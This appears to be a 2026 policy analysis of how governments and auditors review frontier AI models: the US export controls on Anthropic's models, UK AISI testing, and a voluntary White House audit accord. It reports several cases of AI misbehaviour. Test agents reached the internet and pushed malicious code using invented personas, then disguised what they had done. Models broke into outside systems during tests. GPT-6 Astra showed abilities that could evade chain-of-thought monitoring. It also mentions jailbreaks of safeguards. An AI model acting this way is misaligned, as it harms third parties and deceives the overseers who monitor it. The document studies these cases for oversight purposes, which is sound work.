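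Nobody has published the joint edits, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies asked for or whether they got it, and a charge of capture remains unproved. The absent companies have a clearer complaint, because Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nolan (2026) cites critics who fear that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. This resembles Stigler's worry, although the review's burdens fall mostly on the leading companies. The others lack information and perhaps a place among the trusted partners.

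### Rules that only participants can read

The public knows about the framework from people who heard about the August meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, employees would have limited access to the model, which would have to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices, rather than a single agency, would take part.

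The framework leaves out open models, even though review before release matters more for them than for closed ones. A developer can switch off a closed model within hours, as Anthropic had done in June, but cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent advocate of open models, had staff at the August meetings, but there is no evidence that they obtained the exemption.

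The White House said the framework was complete but declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House did not have to "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision baffling and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and no release was known by early December.

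The argument for keeping tests secret, that companies could cheat by studying them, hardly applies to a notice period, a confidentiality rule or a list of who may read the results. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn which companies the framework covers, which criteria the evaluators use or who the trusted partners are. Without those facts, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

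The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more narrowly that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside party with the technical skill to catch an error checks the decision. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These laboratories work for the government under long-term contracts, and include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and staff with experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

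The assessors would add time and cost, but a manageable amount according to the paper. They would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government, because the laboratories named in the paper hold contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that wants another contract may hesitate to tell the NSA that it is wrong. Even so, the assessors would provide a second opinion within the classified process, which the order does not. Publishing criteria for trusted partners would be even easier, since a list of qualifications would not help an attacker.

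### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to some members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives selected organisations its models for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company spent thousands of hours before the launch working with the American government, UK AISI and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards, and no tester found a universal jailbreak.

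Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026) reports that on the Thursday Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, to say that the models could be jailbroken. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards, and it identified software flaws and in one case showed how to exploit one. The Decoder reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

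Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or pull the model, and that it reluctantly imposed controls when he refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

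A letter from Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

The government and Anthropic also disagree about how much Amazon had found. The government's worry is understandable, because anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique fell far short of that. In its own tests, every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling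 the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The government has not published its evidence, so the public has mostly heard Anthropic's side.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, shows that the dispute is partly about what should trigger a restriction. Officials could restrict a model based on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, or they could restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, regardless of what else is on the market. Anthropic's tests are a good defence under the first rule but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks the second, stricter rule deserves more respect than its critics give it, since nobody can take back an ability after it spreads. But if Anthropic's tests are right, this ability had already spread.

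The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that the NSA and the testing centre, which had had little influence on the decision to impose controls, judged the first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made further changes. By its own figures, a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

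Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. In exchange, according to a Reuters report carried by DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he did not define what would trigger reimposition or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

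Anthropic described its side of the bargain in more detail. It promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, access to the safeguards on those models, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It also offered staff to work beside the government's evaluators and "a significant compute allocation" for their tests. The testing centre has a small budget and needs that computing power, but a government reviewer that runs its tests on a developer's machines has the same difficulty being independent as METR does.

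### The two legal grounds

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad or shares them with foreigners in the United States. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, but it had never used one so broadly.

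The letter has two grounds, according to lawyers at Mayer Brown writing on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

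The department had to stretch both grounds to justify the order. It had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, only its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces). The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, though it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. The lawyers accept that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, but that ground concerns particular countries, and the department used it to restrict foreigners of every nationality.

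A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the public notice procedure in the 2018 act, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction.

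A government threat can be effective even when its legal basis is weak. A model earns its developer the most when it is new and rivals have not caught up, and a company that expects to win in court may still lose the revenue from those weeks. Anthropic thought the order against it was unjustified but complied within hours.

### OpenAI's staged release

Less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI wrote that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because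 it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official objected when news reports described this as a government clearance. The official said that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process very productive, while Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained of "far too much confusion" in the vetting of models.

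The testing centre's earlier record included no case of a company delaying a launch at a reviewer's request. In this case, OpenAI held back general release for 13 days without a legal order. But the request came from two White House offices that were still building a framework for testing models, and OpenAI did not link it to any flaw a tester had found. The delay is therefore better evidence of the White House's influence than of the influence of review.

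### Whether the threat strengthens the review

One reading of these events is that voluntary review works because the government can take harsher action. By officials' account, Anthropic refused when they asked it to withdraw Fable. It withdrew the model when Lutnick ordered it to. OpenAI had watched this happen and agreed to a request. Two bodies of testers judged Anthropic's first repairs too weak, which led to better ones, though neither body could have kept the model off the market by itself. In the calculation at the start, most of the pressure on a company came from an authority that had never examined its model, and after June no developer could assume that authority would go unused.

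For the threat to improve safety, though, repairing a flaw must make punishment less likely. Take the same invented company, for which a repair means a delay costing $50 million and government action would cost $1 billion. Suppose the chance of such action is 10 percent if it releases the flawed model. If officials act on what testers find, a repair might cut the chance to 2 percent. It is then worth

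(0.10 − 0.02) × $1,000m = $80m,

and the company makes it. If officials act mainly on other things, such as a call from a rival or the company's standing at the White House, a repair might cut the chance only to 8 percent. It is then worth $20 million, and the company releases the model with the flaw. The threatened loss is the same in both cases. In the second case the company would do better to spend $5 million on friends in Washington, if that brought the chance down to 4 percent and so saved it $60 million.

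The evidence is mixed on which case is closer to the truth. Once the controls were in place, officials seem to have tied relief to technical work, and Sacks's account ties the original order to a refusal to fix a specific problem. But months of cooperation and thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the government, did not protect Anthropic from an order that came about a day after a telephone call. Officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" an executive order that was voluntary. They did not withdraw other companies' models that, in Anthropic's tests, could do the same thing. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick explained in September why the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

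A company that hears this learns to keep officials happy, which may or may not make its models safer. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray had predicted in June that the voluntary terms could harden into expectations. That happens in many industries and can work well when everyone can read the expectations, but here even the companies had trouble knowing what they were. It therefore seems more accurate to say that in June 2026 unexplained power made review neither voluntary nor accountable. The government used the threat to get access, repairs and a delay, but the public cannot tell whether it threatened the right model or had the right reason, and neither can Congress unless its questions are answered.

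A published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions could address the problem without weakening the government. Hoefer points out that the testing centre can already assess what models can do, but that this standard is missing. Anthropic has begun drafting part of one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls. But if the government adopted the companies' scale unchanged, the companies would have written the rule for when the government may act against them.

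On the night it switched off its models, Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent and fair process. A leading developer can handle such a process more easily than a small one, and in June 2026 Anthropic had just seen what could happen without it. Even so, a company under review was asking for its reviewer to have the power that Executive Order 14409 had withheld.

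## Britain's AI Security Institute

Like the American centre, UK AISI has no enforcement powers, but its budget is much larger and its funding is planned until 2030. It also still publishes its findings on American models, which the American centre has apparently not done since June 2026. If review without enforcement powers can work well anywhere, it should work at UK AISI.

### Money and people

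The institute is a directorate of a government ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Estimates put its budget at six to eight times the American centre's, and they differ mostly in how they count the American money. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, almost six times the $15 million that Transformer counts for the American centre, including a loan. The current £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times the $10 million that Congress appropriated.

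Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the government called the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. The institute's budget will not grow before 2030, though, so inflation will reduce its value while models become harder to test.

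The institute is publicly funded, so it does not rely on developers' fees, but it remains close to politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. According to Transformer, such links give the institute more influence across government than the American centre has. They could also make it reluctant to embarrass a government that wants AI investment, although there is no public evidence that ministers have suppressed a finding.

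### Access by agreement

The AI Security Institute gets access to models through agreements with their developers. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. A 2024 agreement also allows the institute and its American counterpart to share access to models. The two bodies jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release that year.

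These agreements can give testers access to more than the model. As a trusted partner, the institute may switch off a company's filters against cyber misuse. One of the institute's teams attacks the monitoring systems that companies use internally to catch misbehaving models.

The institute publishes a selection of its findings and names the models. In 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in September it published an unwelcome finding about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched that month. OpenAI seems to have kept cooperating, because in December the institute reported on the company's next model, tested with the cyber safeguards off. This is some evidence that a reviewer without a right of access doesn't have to flatter companies to be invited back, but it is limited because outsiders cannot see which findings the institute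 chose not to publish.

### The accident in July

On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been testing seven models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had gone onto the internet and acted against real people and organisations.

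AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. Most of the actions, however, were part of one agent's sustained effort to put malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

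The institute had made several mistakes. It had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, but had not told them to use it only for that. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alarm. The institute admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reassess it. It contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

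The institute published its account on 4 August, only a week after the alarm, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and said it intended to have METR carry out an outside review. Anthropic planned its own assessment of the transcripts, separate from its review of other incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The institute's account was unusually candid for an organisation describing its own failure. But a reviewer that is allowed to turn off the safeguards on the world's most capable models is a source of danger, and the public should not have to depend on its own account of an accident. An outside review is the right remedy, and it would be better if it were required rather than voluntary.

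### What the testers found in GPT-6 Astra

Five weeks later the institute had a new test based on such cases. The test placed GPT-6 Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so GPT-6 Astra could not reach any real system.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, 3 September, reports that the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulations, or 12 percent. The attacks included planting malicious code and using false identities to deceive developers. When the testers stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 in 500. The model often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and the testers could not tell how far this explained its behaviour. The result would be much less worrying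 if the model attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, but the institute was not reassured, because models in earlier incidents had wrongly called real surroundings simulated before acting against them.

In the same document, OpenAI presents the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's summary of the institute's test had not included that comparison, so a customer who read only OpenAI's document would not have learned of it. Both findings can be true, since a model may behave better at ordinary work and worse when stuck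 on a hacking problem. The case is a good argument for a reviewer that designs its own tests and publishes under its own name.

The institute also examined whether people could supervise GPT-6 Astra by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. OpenAI and others monitor this reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Such monitoring works less well if a model can reason without writing anything down or can control what its written reasoning reveals. The testers estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems with a difficulty rating of 30.9 minutes half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra followed instructions about the content of its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol. The testers concluded that Astra's abilities could help it evade monitoring, but they did not test whether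 it could do so.

OpenAI had found a similar decline in its own tests and released the model anyway, saying the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. At launch, the company extended its monitoring of misbehaviour to outside users, but it attributes this to its internal experience with the model, not to the institute's findings. The testers also found that up to 80 percent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in long simulated hacking runs. OpenAI published this finding but did not say alongside it whether it had fixed the problem.

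Companies' documents rarely show whether a repair came before a launch, and the best-described repairs are still those to Anthropic's filters in 2025. In its December 2025 statement, DSIT reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute probably deserves some credit for the improvement, but the companies were also attacking and repairing their own systems, and the figure does not show how much each contributed.

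The change in how GPT-6 Astra reasons is probably harder to fix than a jailbreak. It arose during training, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it launched the model, so removing it first might have delayed the launch for a long time.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its defences. Earlier ranges had a planted route for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy did not. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra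 cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate systems of Windows accounts for the company's corporate, management and research sides, so that an intruder in one would not automatically control the others. The network encrypted or signed its internal traffic, and administrators worked from a dedicated machine. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login. The testers told it to obtain a scrambled form of the research side's main administrator password, which an attacker can use much like the password itself, but gave it no hints. Having learned from July, they also kept the internet off and, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports, monitored the models separately to keep them within the test.

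GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished; an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. A model with a 75 percent chance of success on each run would succeed in all 12 only about 3 percent of the time, though 12 successes do not prove that a model always succeeds.

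GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A dozen runs at $168 would cost about $2,000, so computing cost little compared with the five months of skilled work that went into the range. The institute now needs a harder range, and the next models will arrive soon.

A setup error in the range's router also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected servers without breaking into the outward-facing machines, and so skipped the intended first stage of the attack. No account suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked this advantage, so the error probably doesn't explain why the newer models did better. But it means the test cannot show whether they could break in from outside. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that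 the next version of the test will cover both starting positions.

Other conditions made the network easier to attack than a well-run company's. The cyber safeguards on the models were off, no security team was watching, and the testers had disabled one of Windows' protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. However, the institute believes that a bigger budget or a human guide would have improved the models' results, and the NCSC thinks that many real networks have weaker defences than this one.

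### After the result

The report came too late to affect either launch. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, the company replied that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra had come out two weeks earlier, with stricter limits and a separate check on users who want its cyber functions. OpenAI may have known the results before they were published, but there is no account of it changing a release because of them.

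The report also did not change OpenAI's risk rating. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish, given only a broad goal. In August the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and at launch it concluded that the model had. The institute's finding supported the rating for both models, according to News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). That support is slightly limited because the test skipped the first stage of an attack, while OpenAI's criterion covers attacks from start to finish. But OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra did not depend on Zero Energy, because the model had already broken into a widely used browser and an operating system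 in the company's tests.

The most visible response came from the NCSC, which published advice the same day. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to fix known weaknesses within hours instead of days and to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also expected models that anyone can download to reach similar abilities during 2027, because the institute had found that such models were only four to six months behind the leading ones.

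Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes Haigh's admission that only the urgency of the advice was new. Still, a government that knows what is coming can warn the likely victims, and to do this a reviewer needs accurate results more than power over the developer. Warnings are especially useful for downloadable models, which no British regulator could recall. But they move the work and the cost to hospitals, councils and companies that did not build the model, and these organisations too may ignore them.

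### Time, access and the promised law

The government says the institute's early access to models has improved since 2024, but testing time remains short. In its section of the GPT-6 Astra document, the institute warned that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It could not finish testing how well people could monitor the model when it worked as an agent, which is when the model would be most dangerous.

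A company can also narrow access without refusing it. The institute planned to supervise its own hacking tests, the kind that went wrong in July, using summaries of the model's reasoning, but these were often missing for GPT-6 Astra. This matters even if OpenAI didn't intend it, because only the company could supply what the institute needed to test safely.

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. Two years later there was still no law on testing models before release, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still describing legislation as a possibility, according to eWeek.

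A serious argument for leaving the institute without enforcement powers is that companies might cooperate less if it had them. Companies now let its staff switch off filters, attack internal monitors and talk to engineers, and a statute could hardly list all of this in advance. If a finding could lead to a fine or a ban, a company's lawyers would want to check every document before the testers saw it, and the company might then provide only what the law required. Most of the leading developers are also American. They could delay a model's British launch, or ask for help from the American government, which has told its own testing centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

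This argument is stronger against giving the institute power to punish than against giving it a right to test. Parliament could require developers to give the institute a minimum period of access before releasing a model in Britain, while keeping deeper cooperation voluntary and leaving any penalties to another authority. Companies might still become more guarded, and nobody can know how much until a government tries it. But under the present arrangement the institute doesn't have time to run some tests, and missing tests are easy to overlook. A developer that already sends its models early would mainly have to send them a few weeks sooner under such a law.

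## Auditors hired by the companies they check

In an accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, six leading American AI companies each promised to hire an outside auditor to examine whether its safety controls work. These auditors have no public mandate, and the accord does not stop the companies from choosing and paying them. Companies have chosen and paid their financial auditors for generations. Companies in the Indian state of Gujarat did the same with their pollution auditors until researchers tested an alternative. Both cases offer stronger evidence about company-paid review than AI audits do so far.

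### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models, during an internal test. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a large number of AI agents entering the platform without authorisation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then disclosed further incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation, but in its own assessment it faulted them for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

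By late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report that Common Dreams quotes. Many of these may prove trivial. But as Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, the companies discovered virtually all the known cases only after the event, so the monitoring that should have caught them in progress had failed. People may also have failed, since *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives called for faster testing. An outsider with access to a company's logs and employees might have noticed either problem.

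In the week of the accord, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. A company can evidently hold back a model without an auditor or regulator telling it to, but outsiders then have to trust its reasons.

### The four layers

Trump signed the accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the American centre, had representatives at the White House that day but did not sign.

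The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord, which describes four layers of oversight. First, each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that any problems are fixed. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

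National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that banks, manufacturers and listed companies routinely use independent testing and auditing to manage risk. The government testers CAISI and UK AISI mostly try to find out what a model can do. An auditor of controls checks whether monitoring was switched on and whether anyone read the alerts, which outside testers can seldom see. But the auditor checks whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a weak monitor that works as designed could pass.

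Sanger writes that the signatories also agreed to embed outside experts in their development process, with the power to blow the whistle, but the quoted wording contains no such promise. The claim seems to come from separate pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* cites those pledges as a reason to think the accord adds little to what the companies had already promised.

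Accepting outside evaluators was a bigger change for the administration. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many of them because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks, who by then was no longer Trump's AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An auditor may therefore have to satisfy a suspicious White House as well as the company that pays it.

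The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

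The sequence is slightly odd because auditors may start work a month before the company has settled the audit standards, and the directors may review compliance before any audit has finished.

### What the signatories left open

Nobody has to approve the auditor, since the signatories named no supervising agency and created no certification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they also did not provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could hire a demanding evaluator or one that mainly wants the contract. "Independent" presumably rules out an employee, but the signatories did not say whether it rules out a firm that also sells the company consulting, or one that relies on the company's computing credits.

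The companies will write the standards themselves. They promised to meet regularly to establish best practices, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association. The meetings may be useful, because engineers at rival companies know more about these controls than almost anyone else. But they also let the companies being audited design the whole audit together. Competitors who agree to slow down may also be breaking competition law. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the rate at which they improve. The Center for AI Safety thinks the promise to meet could matter more than anything else in the accord if it works as an informal antitrust waiver.

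The companies did not commit to publishing anything. The auditor reports to a committee of directors, who owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The audit also has no deadline, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December has met its commitment for that day even if the auditor takes two years.

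In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. He writes that any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove them false. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to hold meetings. Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign takeovers for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

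Martin's other objection is financial. Strong safety work takes staff and computing power away from improving products, and a company has a business reason to accept that only if extra spending on safety returns at least as much as extra spending on stronger models. The accord doesn't change either return. An auditor could change them a little by finding problems that would later prove expensive, if the directors believe the auditor.

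### A promise the Federal Trade Commission could enforce

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it may also be enforceable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, could punish a company that broke its public promises. The companies choose their auditors, who need no government licence. This has practical merits while the field is so young, because a licensing office set up today would have to decide what a competent AI auditor knows before anyone has done many audits, and it might keep out the people best able to learn.

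The legal idea is sound, because federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and for more than 25 years the FTC has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even though no law required those terms. The accord is harder to use this way, since a statement that companies "should" do something deceives nobody if they don't. But the signatories also wrote at the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and the December announcement added specific acts and dates. The FTC would have a fairly clear case against a company that falsely told the public in January that it had hired an independent auditor, but a company that hired a weak auditor and said no more would be much harder to pursue.

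Facebook's history shows how slow this route can be. In 2012 the company settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first deception of this kind, but it agreed to an order requiring regular assessments by an outside professional. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PwC to do them. PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, a period in which Facebook had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data taken from its users. In 2019, seven years after the settlement, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the order.

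The FTC's current attitude is unclear. Duball noted that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has nevertheless opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that is negotiating the accord's deadlines with those companies. This role could make his threats more credible, because he knows exactly what the companies promised. But it also gives him a stake in the accord's success, and a prosecution would make the accord's failure public.

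### How companies kept the promises of 2023

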